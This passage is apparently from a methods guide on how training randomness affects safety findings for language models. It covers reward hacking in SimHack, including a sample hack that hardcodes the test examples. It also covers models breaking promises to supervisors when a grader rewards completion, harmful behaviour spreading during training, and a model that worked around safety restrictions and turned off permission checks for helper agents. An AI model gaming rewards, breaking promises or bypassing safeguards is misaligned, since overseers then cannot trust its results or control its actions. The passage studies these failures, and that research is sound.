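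Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly misaligned. This training overlaps directly with the test, which includes questions about human safety, whereas insecure code is only indirectly related to it. We would expect this contrast from underspecification, because chance matters less when the training data determine a behaviour more directly. But the result comes from 12 different models rather than repeated runs of one procedure, so it does not show that any one of them would become misaligned every time.

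## Report unwanted behaviour that begins at different points in training

Unwanted behaviour can begin at any step of training, and that step may differ widely between runs of the same procedure. A model that looks safe when training ends might have become unsafe if training had continued for another hundred steps. A report should therefore state how many runs showed the behaviour and when it began in each of them.

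Reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, is a common example. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained language models on programming problems with such flaws. One problem asks for a function that returns the nth digit of the sequence 1, 2, 3, ..., 10, 11, ... and gives two examples, where the answer is 3 for n = 3 and 0 for n = 11. A program earns full reward if it passes either the complete tests or just the examples. A model can write "if n is 3, return 3; if n is 11, return 0" and get full reward for a program that is useless for every other n.

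A model may write such programs only rarely at first. As in the three-action example, early luck affects when the behaviour gains a lead and starts to grow quickly.

### The count depends on the length of training

Suppose a researcher plans ten runs of 400 steps each. Hacking takes over in five of them, at steps 80, 120, 150, 210 and 300. One run crashes at step 180 without having hacked, and the other four reach step 400 unaffected. The number of runs that hacked depends on when the researcher stops:

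| Length of training | Runs that hacked |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1 of 10 |
| 200 steps | 3 of 10 |
| 400 steps | 5 of 10 |

In this example, the same procedure produces hacking in one of ten runs or five of ten, depending on how long training lasts. Two studies can therefore report different counts just because one trained for longer, so a count should always come with the number of training steps.

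In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained language models for 300 steps to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful habits. A model with four billion parameters showed no increase in harmful encouragement during the first half of training. The behaviour then rose sharply, and by the end this model was worse than two smaller ones. A 150-step study would have missed the increase. The result is an average over three seeds, so the runs may not all have changed at the same time.

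In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used ten seeds per condition and trained for long enough that any hacking should have become established. Their main measure was the share of runs that hacked.

### A mean curve can hide sudden changes

Suppose that in each affected run, the model goes from hacking in 0% of its responses to 100% at the onset. The mean over the runs still in progress would be 10% at step 100, 33% at step 200 and 56% at step 400. At any given step, each model would hack either always or never, but a graph of this mean would look as if training slowly taught every model to hack about half the time.

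Psychologists encountered this problem long before machine learning researchers. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn rules, describes an early warning by the psychologist William Estes that endless combinations of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. If learners discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group average at any moment combines those who know the rule with those who don't. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) argue that such averaging helped convince neuroscientists that animals learn from rewards slowly and gradually.

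Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest aligning individual learning curves at the point where each animal reaches a set level of performance, then averaging them. Researchers can likewise align training runs at the point where hacking begins, to see how abrupt the change is. Runs that never start hacking can't be aligned this way, so the graph covers only runs that hacked, just as a success-conditional result covers only runs that succeeded. It should be accompanied by a plot that shows each run as a separate line from step 0.

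### How to estimate the share of unaffected runs

The first step is to define the onset precisely. Deng and colleagues use the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. A complete definition also specifies how to recognise a hack and how often to check for one. With checks every 50 steps, an onset recorded at step 150 could have occurred at any time after step 100. Requiring two consecutive checks above the threshold, as Reveron-Fonseca did, reduces the effect of evaluation noise.

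Some runs end without an onset. For the four unaffected runs in the example, we know only that any onset would come after step 400, and for the crashed run, after step 180. Medical statisticians call such observations censored. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the standard method for handling them, which applies equally to relapses in patients and hacking in training runs.

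Leaving out the censored runs would make hacking seem to start earlier than it does. The median onset among the five runs that hacked is step 150, but only three of all ten runs had hacked by then.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each run for as long as the researcher can observe it. At each step with an onset, let n be the number of runs that are still in progress and unaffected just before it, and d the number that begin to hack. The estimated share still unaffected at step t is

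S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all onset steps up to t.

For the ten runs, this gives:

| Step | Event | Unaffected runs just before | Factor | Estimated unaffected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Onset | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 120 | Onset | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 150 | Onset | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 180 | Crash | 7 | None | 70% |
| 210 | Onset | 6 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 300 | Onset | 5 | 4/5 | 47% |
| 400 | End of training | 4 | None | 47% |

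The crash does not lower the estimate, but it leaves fewer runs in the calculation, so each later onset lowers the estimate by more. When the run crashed, six other runs were still unaffected, and four of those six stayed that way. If the crashed run had the same 4/6 chance of staying unaffected, the expected number of unaffected runs would be 4 + 4/6 = 4.67 out of ten, or 47%.

The estimated median onset is step 300, where the curve first falls below 50%. With so few runs, the uncertainty is large. Greenwood's formula, a common method, applied on a log-log scale, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 74% for the unaffected share at step 400. Clark and colleagues warn that the end of such a curve is often too uncertain to interpret, because few subjects remain. The curve also does not show what would happen after step 400.

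Researchers can compare two training methods with the log-rank test. It compares the number of onsets under each method with the number expected if both methods had the same risk at every step. Its power depends mainly on the number of onsets. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one method halves the risk at every step, researchers need about 65 onsets in total, far more than most studies of language models can produce.

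*Too much information* (2022) applied this method to programs that solve logic problems, including some that had not found a solution when the researchers stopped them.

### When crashes are related to hacking

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that a crashed run was as likely to start hacking later as the runs that continued. This is reasonable if the run crashed because a machine lost power, but not if hacking itself causes crashes.

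Suppose hacking makes a model's answers longer. Five of ten runs exhaust the memory and crash just before half of their answers are hacks, and the other five never hack. The researcher records five crashes and no onsets, so the estimated unaffected share is 100%, even though half of the runs were about to reach onset. The estimate can instead be too low if the runs that crash have stopped learning and might never have hacked.

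*Countdown-Code* (2026) hints that breakdowns and hacking may be related. When language models in that study began hacking, their true performance stopped improving in two cases and fell in two others. A fall in performance is not a breakdown, and the hacking may have caused it, but these results are a reason not to assume that breakdowns and hacking are independent.

A simple safeguard is to calculate the result twice, assuming first that every crashed run would have hacked and then that none would have. In the example, four of ten runs are unaffected if the crashed run would have hacked, and five if it would not have. The unaffected share is between 40% and 50%, whatever caused the crash. The range widens with more crashes. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a more elaborate remedy that gives extra weight to the remaining patients who most resemble those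 who dropped out. This method requires records of what predicts dropping out, and ten runs rarely provide enough data.

Researchers also need to decide whether to estimate what would happen without crashes. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* discusses the same choice for artificial hips. A patient who dies can no longer need a replacement hip, so treating deaths as ordinary censoring overstates how many patients will need one. In the ten-run example, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 53% of runs would hack by step 400 if none crashed. Of the runs started, 50% hacked, 10% crashed first and 40% did neither. These three figures better describe the procedure as it is, crashes included.

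### SimHack: predicting the onset before training

Deng and colleagues wanted to predict when hacking would take over before doing the full run. They found that a model that already hacks more often is not always taken over sooner. The onset also depends on the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate. Even with these fixed, repeated runs reached the onset at different steps. SimHack therefore predicts a distribution of onsets, because a single predicted step would be wrong for most runs.

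#### How the simulator works

SimHack does not simulate the network's weights. For each programming problem, it keeps three probabilities: that the model's response is correct, that it is a hack, or that it is neither. The researchers estimate the starting values by sampling many responses from the untrained model. Each simulated training step then has three parts:

1. Draw responses at random from the current probabilities.
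2. Compare the reward of each response with the average for the same problem.
3. Update the probabilities for all problems, since learning to hack one problem can make the model more likely to hack others.

The probabilities come from scores through the softmax function, as in the three-action example. Apart from a smoothing term, the update is

new shift = old shift + step size × (a × old shift + b),

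where the shift is how far training has moved a score from its starting value. The numbers a and b depend on the responses just drawn, and SimHack learns this dependence from real runs. Because the responses are random, each simulation can reach the onset at a different step.

#### The test

The researchers collected 325 training runs with 33 combinations of settings, which they call recipes. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted when a model with 4 billion parameters would start hacking under eight recipes, simulating each one 100 times. In these runs, the model could hack by writing its own version of the function that tests its code.

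They also trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. To get a baseline, they split each set of ten runs at random into two groups of five, used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual median.

| Recipe | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
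| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most often hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most often hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 responses per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 responses per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The right-hand column shows that the median onsets of two groups of five runs with the same recipe differed by almost a quarter on average. Five runs are therefore too few to locate an onset precisely.

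SimHack's error was about half that of a small sample of real runs, though this doesn't show that it would be more accurate than a larger sample. Some of its error probably comes from chance variation in the five runs it was used to predict.

The zeros in the first row probably arise because Deng and colleagues set the onset to the last training step for runs that never had one. If nearly all runs with the lower learning rate ended without an onset, both methods would predict the last step and appear perfect. Without the lower learning rate runs, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. Using the last step for runs without an onset has little effect on a median when most runs reach the onset, but it makes a mean too early.

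SimHack's advantage varied on the other measures. It ranked the recipes by median onset more accurately than five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 (1 would be a perfect ranking). The researchers also predicted the step by which a fifth of the runs would have hacked, which matters to someone who wants to stop training before hacking begins. They penalised predictions that were too late four times as heavily as those that were too early. On this measure, SimHack was hardly better than the five real runs, with an average penalty of 7.9% compared with 8.3%.

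However, it takes much less compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total. A single run of the larger model took about 49, so five runs for each of the eight recipes would take nearly 2,000.

#### Choosing a safer order of problems

Deng and colleagues then used SimHack's simulations to choose four promising orders of the training problems and tested them with real runs. On average, the unwanted behaviour began 96.6% later than with four simpler orders. Because they measured this delay in real runs, luck in the simulations could not inflate it. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before the behaviour began, 4.7% more in relative terms.

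A later onset is useful if training stops before it, but it does not show that the model would never hack. The tests also used the same problem set and model family as the runs SimHack learned from, and the researchers knew in advance which hack to look for. The results do not show whether SimHack could predict the onset of a hack nobody has thought of.

### Inoculation midtraining: what the average hid

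The same reporting problem arises when the reward encourages harmful behaviour and researchers want to stop it from spreading. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on documents describing AI systems that behave harmfully only in a special mode, marked by an invented word. They then used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice while telling the model in the prompt that it was in this mode. Afterwards, they tested whether the model also behaved harmfully outside the mode.

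They compared documents on three topics (risky advice, AI systems that go rogue, and misuse by malicious people) with a mixture of all three, called Combined Unsafe. Another condition, inoculation prompting, used no special documents and instead told the model during reinforcement learning that it was a harmful assistant.

When dangerous advice was the only task, Combined Unsafe was the only condition that kept harmful behaviour outside the mode near zero in every seed, both on requests for advice and on unrelated questions. In every other condition, including inoculation prompting, the behaviour spread in at least one seed.

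The paper's main graphs show means over seeds, which hide large differences in when harmful behaviour began. Over 2,000 training steps, seeds of the same model began to show it several hundred steps apart, and some never did. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the mean combines runs at different stages of the same transition and does not match any single run. They therefore advise readers to consult the appendix, which plots each seed separately.

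In a second experiment in the same paper, the model also had to follow detailed formatting instructions. This skill improved steadily in every run, so the mean resembled the individual curves and was a fair summary of them.

#### How much the consistent result shows

The second experiment had three seeds for most conditions. If the first also had three, and Combined Unsafe succeeded in all of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 37% of such runs succeed (0.05^(1/3)). The result would also be weak evidence that Combined Unsafe is better than inoculation prompting. If only one of the six runs failed, and the two methods were equally reliable, the failure would be equally likely to occur in either group. In the second experiment, inoculation prompting did better on questions without formatting instructions.

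In the second experiment, training stopped after a fixed number of steps, so a low final rate of harmful behaviour may mean that the method contained the behaviour or that the model had not yet learned it. Failed agents can similarly look safe because they cannot hack. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also tested the models with the special mode switched on. A model that is harmful in the mode and harmless outside it has learned the behaviour and contained it. One control model, trained on documents about baking, had low rates in both situations, so its low rate outside the mode was not evidence of containment.

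The researchers also left two runs with inoculation prompting out of all figures and later trained a replacement. They had evaluated one of the two only halfway, which is a reasonable ground for excluding it. In the other, the model's ability to follow instructions had collapsed. That is an outcome of training, so an unconditional result would have to include it.

A further experiment gives more reason to doubt that Combined Unsafe works consistently. The researchers repeated the document stage with a new sample of the same kind and amount of text, then ran reinforcement learning again. The new model was much worse at containing harmful behaviour than the original. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that chance also affects whether the document stage works. The successful seeds had all started from the same document-stage model, so they show only how much reinforcement learning varies from that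 starting point. To measure how reliable the whole procedure is, researchers would have to repeat the document stage for each run.

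## What to report when only one large run is affordable

Developers usually train a large language model only once because each run is so expensive. The compute needed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Every model in Pythia, a family of public research models, was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so one run of the largest, with 12 billion parameters, takes about as much compute as 29 runs of the model with 410 million. When van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues repeated the pretraining of five Pythia sizes for *PolyPythias* (2025), they stopped at 410 million parameters to save compute.

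One run can support a claim about the checkpoint it produced or a claim that a result is possible, but it provides almost no evidence about how often that result occurs. If the run has a property, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of runs with that property is 5%. If the run lacks the property, the corresponding upper bound is 95%.

Saving more checkpoints from the run does not change these bounds, because the checkpoints only show when a behaviour appeared in that run and how it grew. In another run, the behaviour could appear much later or never, as happened with some seeds in the experiments on reward hacking and inoculation.

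### Four checkpoints of one o3 run

A July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues), shows how much researchers can learn from one run. It examines reward-seeking, which is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader's preferences acts the same as one that follows its developers' preferences whenever those preferences agree.

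The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the model is reward-seeking by this definition.

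They applied the method to checkpoints of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with about 300 attempts per figure:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
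|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew by 62 points. With 300 attempts per figure, the increase has a standard error of about 4.5 points from evaluation noise, so the two checkpoints differ.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. This took 36 fine-tunes for each of four checkpoints. On average over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preference grew relative to each of the others between the early and late checkpoints, with a calculated probability of 1.000. The evidence was mixed on some individual tests.

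That probability applies to the two checkpoints and not to the next o3 run, because all 144 fine-tunes descend from a single reinforcement learning run. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of an increase comes from one run of one model family. Two other models provide some further evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them with reinforcement learning until they cheated on coding tests. On one style question, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. These results make it less likely that the o3 run was a fluke, but each comes from a single run that used a different training procedure from o3's.

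#### What the repeat check covered

Each rate in the study comes from one fine-tune. To see how much the rate might vary between fine-tunes, Højmark and colleagues trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, five times on different random samples of documents. They measured how often it wrote a Python list comprehension instead of an equivalent loop. The five rates ranged from 82% to 88% partway through fine-tuning and from 82% to 86% at the end.

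With 200 to 245 usable answers per model, each rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even if all five models were identical, their highest and lowest rates would typically differ by about 6 points, so the check showed no variation beyond evaluation noise.

But the five fine-tunes were far from independent, because any two shared 81–84% of their documents. The paper therefore calls the spread a lower bound on the variation between fully independent sets of documents. The fine-tunes also used an earlier version of the method, on one setting and one model. The check makes it unlikely that fine-tuning noise produced the 62-point increase, but it gives no information about how a second reinforcement learning run would turn out.

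### Repeating only the last stage

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers often repeat only the last stage of training. Like repeated evaluations of one model, this reduces only part of the uncertainty. Let P be the standard deviation that the earlier stages cause in the final score, and F the standard deviation that the last stage causes. If a researcher runs the last stage k times from one starting model, the average score has

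variance = P² + F²/k.

Suppose that P is 6 percentage points, F is 3, and evaluation noise is negligible:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One complete run | 6.7 points |
| One starting model, last stage run five times | 6.1 points |
| Five complete runs | 3.0 points |

Even the last stage of training alone can affect safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of ordinary instructions. They used five seeds for each of the four combinations of model and data, and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in all four combinations, although the training data contained no safety-related questions.

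The effect was therefore consistent in direction but varied in size. In the most extreme case, a Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. Variation that large could hide smaller effects. On average, the Llama models were more harmful when they chose their words more randomly, but Fraser and colleagues note that a researcher with only one seed might have concluded otherwise.

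The paper's 150 fine-tuned checkpoints come from only 30 runs, all of which started from the same two pretrained models.

The choice of stage to repeat can change the conclusion. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models and found that the weaknesses that testing found in a model carried over far better to a new post-training seed than to a new pretraining run. Similarly, when O'Brien and colleagues repeated their document stage, the new model was much worse than the original at containing harmful behaviour.

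### Alignment midtraining with one seed per setting

The document stage in that experiment is a form of midtraining, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Alignment midtraining uses documents about the values or rules a model should follow. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well its effects survive later training. They used one seed in most settings because more midtraining runs would have taken too much time and compute.

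Their models assign crews to voyages in an invented trading world. A model can follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples. In the "ambiguous" examples, the fair choice was also the cheapest. They then tested the models on voyages where the two choices differed:

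| Midtraining documents | Fine-tuning examples | Fair choice | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| Charter | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% | 82% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 5% | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 38% | 46% |
| Unrelated | All ambiguous | 37% | 55% |

It took only 164 conflicting examples to reverse the charter model's preference. The conversational tests did not detect the change, because the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

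Each row of the table represents one trained model. The 3,000 "runs" the paper lists per result are voyages in the game, not training runs. With that many voyages, the 90% has a margin of error of about 1 point, which covers only evaluation noise.

#### A rough estimate of the missing variation

Baines and colleagues repeated only the last fine-tuning stage, starting from a midtrained model with 12 billion parameters. Their control models give a rough idea of how much the complete procedure varies. For these controls, the researchers midtrained Gemma 3 27B on four different amounts of unrelated text, then gave each version the ambiguous examples. The amount of unrelated text should have little effect on decisions about the charter, but the four models made the fair choice in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of cases.

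The standard deviation of these four results is 7.7 points, while evaluation noise accounts for less than 1 point. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the standard deviation is 4.7 points. These models are not exact repeats, and the amount of text may have affected the results, but they show no consistent trend with it.

A drop from 90% to 13% is far too large to be chance, given this variation. The fair choice also became 11 to 77 percentage points less common in all 13 charter models that had at least 12 billion parameters and received both kinds of fine-tuning. Because these models differ in size and amount of midtraining, the results show that the effect is widespread but don't measure how often one procedure produces it.

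Two charter rules appeared in midtraining but not in fine-tuning. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. If this measure also has a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 10.9 points, so the 11-point gain in Gemma could easily be due to chance.

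### Other partial repeats

Researchers can also repeat other parts of the training:

| What the researcher repeats | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|
| Training from a saved checkpoint onwards, with new data or a new order | The effect of chance before that checkpoint |
| Training after randomising some layers of a finished model | Variation in the weights that the copies share |
| The whole run with the same seed | The effect of other initial weights and another data order |
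| One of many settings, in full | Whether the other settings vary as much |
| The whole procedure on smaller models | Whether the large model behaves in the same way |

Branching from a checkpoint can show the effect of even a short stretch of training. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of their data. After identical post-training, the branches differed in what they refused. The 80 versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B with re-initialised layers also split into two clusters, although they shared most of their starting weights. Variation in a partial repeat means that the complete procedure can vary too, but a lack of variation doesn't rule out variation from the stages that the researcher did not repeat.

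Repeating a run with the same seed is the weakest of these checks. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on a method for updating a model's weights, reports such repeats for two versions of the method in four settings each, and the final loss changed by at most 0.0029. The paper accurately calls this a repeatability check, which it used because testing every combination with independent seeds was impractical.

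#### When a small model gives the wrong answer

Small models can be useful for choosing between options. *DataDecide* (2025) provides models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 collections of text. It tests how often small models correctly predict which collection will produce the better large model. Results on MMLU, a general knowledge test, take much less compute to predict than results on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and some tasks are hard to predict at any size.

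A small model can also show no sign of an effect that appears in a larger one. In the trading experiment, Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model. After 50 million tokens of midtraining and training on the ambiguous examples, the model made the fair choice 12% of the time with charter documents and 9% with unrelated text. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65% and 22%. A hundred runs of the smaller model would have made its estimate more precise without revealing the effect in the larger model.

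#### Public suites of repeated pretraining

Some research groups have published sets of models that differ only in their pretraining seed. *PolyPythias* has ten runs for each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) has 25 runs of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. A researcher can fine-tune each model in a set to see how much the result depends on the pretraining seed, without doing any pretraining.

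*The MultiBERTs* also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to calculate uncertainty. It extends the ordinary bootstrap by resampling both the training seeds and the test questions, so the interval reflects the randomness in both. It can also account for repeated fine-tuning of each pretrained model.

The models in these suites are much smaller than current commercial models, and the suites cover only pretraining, so they cannot show how reinforcement learning varies. On four of the eight tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, models of every size were too weak to do better than random guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues also describe ten runs with 7 billion parameters, but the checkpoints are not public.

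### Do larger models vary less?

A single run would be less of a problem if large models differed little between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found some support for this in *PolyPythias*. They compared five seeds per size by the probabilities that the models give to the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

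divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities that two models give to the same token. If one model gives two words 50% each and another gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. For identical predictions it is zero.

The models first became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and became less alike, even though every model was getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, and did so faster than the smaller ones. The smallest models ended about as different from one another as they had begun. The largest model in this comparison had only 410 million parameters, so extending the trend to models hundreds of times larger is speculative.

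Some results for larger models look stable across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model learns better if it first trains on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets. Most of its results come from single runs, but it includes three seeds for one 3-billion-parameter setting. The average gains across tasks for those seeds were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so its sign depended on the seed.

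Other evidence suggests that size is no protection:

- In *PolyPythias*, only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size. Both were among the ten largest models, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training.
- *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) also tested initial training on other sequences, but in several languages. With identical settings, some runs gained and others lost, in the bigger models as well as the smallest.
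- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Accuracy on many tests varied greatly, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the initial weights changed.
- The three fine-tunes by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, which differed so much in accuracy, started from a model with 35 billion parameters. All three still reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended.

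The two sides partly measure different things. Loss and average scores often vary little between seeds, but individual answers vary more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training on the two tests they examined most closely. On questions with four options and evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option about 62% of the time.

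Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on a small amount of text and combined the predictions of several seeds. Their estimates of the lowest achievable loss differed by at most 0.02 between three seeds. But combining five models instead of using one raised average accuracy on three tests by 3.2 points at 150 million parameters and by 5.5 points at 1.4 billion. Combining identical models would not raise accuracy, so the larger models must still have differed in useful ways.

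Larger models may therefore become more consistent in their average predictions while still varying in some behaviours that matter for safety. All of these experiments used pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, so they do not measure how much reinforcement learning runs of the largest models vary.

### How to word a single-run result

A report on a single run should state how many independent runs there were at each stage of training. For the promise-breaking result, this would be:

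| Stage | Independent runs |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1, with two checkpoints tested |
| Fine-tuning on invented documents | 1 for each checkpoint and set of preferences |
| Evaluation | About 300 attempts for each fine-tuned model |

The report should also state which of these stages the error bars cover. Baines and colleagues do this in one figure caption, where they explain that the intervals come from evaluating a single midtraining seed per model.

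The verb matters too. Højmark and colleagues write in their summary that reinforcement learning "can increase reward-seeking", which is an existence claim and fits a single run. "Reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking" would require repeated runs. A full statement of the result could read:

"We tested an early and a late checkpoint of one reinforcement learning run. Reversing the grader's supposed preference changed the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points in the early checkpoint and 78 points in the late one. Training of this kind can therefore produce a model whose honesty depends strongly on what it has learned about its grader. We did not repeat the run, so we do not know how often this happens. We repeated only the fine-tuning on invented documents, five times, with a smaller model and largely the same documents. The final rates differed by up to 4 points. This is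 a lower bound on the variation from fine-tuning and does not include variation between reinforcement learning runs."

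## What run success rates imply for a deployed system

Suppose that 20% of the runs of a training procedure produce a model with a serious fault, and a company plans to release a model trained this way to 1,000 users. The 20% failure rate affects these users differently depending on whether they all get the same model.

### One model, many models or a series of models

Developers usually train one language model and deploy copies of the same checkpoint. If 20% of training runs produce a fault, then before any testing there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 copies have it and an 80% chance that none do. Separate products can also share a checkpoint. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have different safeguards but identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so both would have any fault in those weights.

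If the company instead sells 1,000 robots that each train their own policy in the owner's home, about 200 of them will have the fault, and the number will rarely fall outside the range of 175 to 225. The share of robots affected is then roughly the share of training runs that are faulty.

A company that regularly retrains its model and replaces the old one takes the risk again with every release.

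| Deployment | What a 20% fault rate means for 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint, copied | 20% chance that all 1,000 have a faulty model, 80% chance that none do |
| One policy trained per machine | About 200 have a faulty model |
| A newly trained model in each release | The 20% chance that all 1,000 are affected recurs with each release |

Some deployments combine a shared training run with separate later ones. If 50 customers each fine-tune the same checkpoint, all 50 models start with any faults the checkpoint has, but a fault that arises during fine-tuning may affect only some of them.

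Shared weights also limit how well one copy can check another. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, says that models that rarely misbehave can help supervise others if their failures are independent. Two copies of a checkpoint might meet this condition if the fault appears only in rare situations, but not if it affects most of what the model does.

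A faulty checkpoint may misbehave in only some conversations. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety restrictions, or started helper agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. This rate measures how often one model behaved this way, not the share of training runs that produce such a model.

### When a direct test is enough

A company can test the checkpoint it plans to release. If the test measures the relevant property precisely, the results of other runs hardly matter. Suppose a robot arm controlled by the checkpoint picks up 9,700 of 10,000 objects under the conditions it will meet in use. Its success rate is 97%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, even if half of the other runs produced policies that can't pick up anything. The run success rate would still help the company estimate the cost of training a replacement.

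The run success rate still matters when a test can miss the fault. For example, if a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Monitoring after release can find such faults because it covers far more conversations, but by then people are already using the model. Over a million conversations, monitoring that detects half of the cases has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

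#### The probability that a model that passes is faulty

Suppose the test catches 90% of faulty models and never rejects a sound one. Of 1,000 runs, 200 produce a faulty model and 800 a sound one. The test catches 180 of the faulty models and misses 20, so 820 models pass. The probability that a passing model is faulty is 20/820, or 2.4%.

With a test that catches only half of the faulty models, 100 faulty and 800 sound models pass, and the probability is 100/900, or 11%. In general, if f is the share of faulty runs and s is the share of faulty models that the test catches,

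probability of a fault after passing = f(1 − s) / (1 − f × s).

| Share of faulty runs | Test catches 50% | Test catches 90% | Test catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that both f and s apply to the model in question and that the test gives no false alarms. If the test rejected 30% of sound models, only 560 of the 800 would pass, and the probability would rise to 20/580, or 3.4%.

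### How to find out what a test misses

A company can't calculate this probability without knowing what share of faults its test catches. The blog post *Calibrating alignment evals* gives the example of a model that passes a safety test 97% of the time. That result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe if the test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%. The post recommends training models to have known faults of different strengths, then measuring how often the test finds them.

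Anthropic has done several exercises of this kind. Its automated audit identified 7 of 10 models instructed to behave strangely. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor found all three models that Anthropic had trained to undermine the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, Anthropic had not explicitly trained the three models to hide their behaviour.

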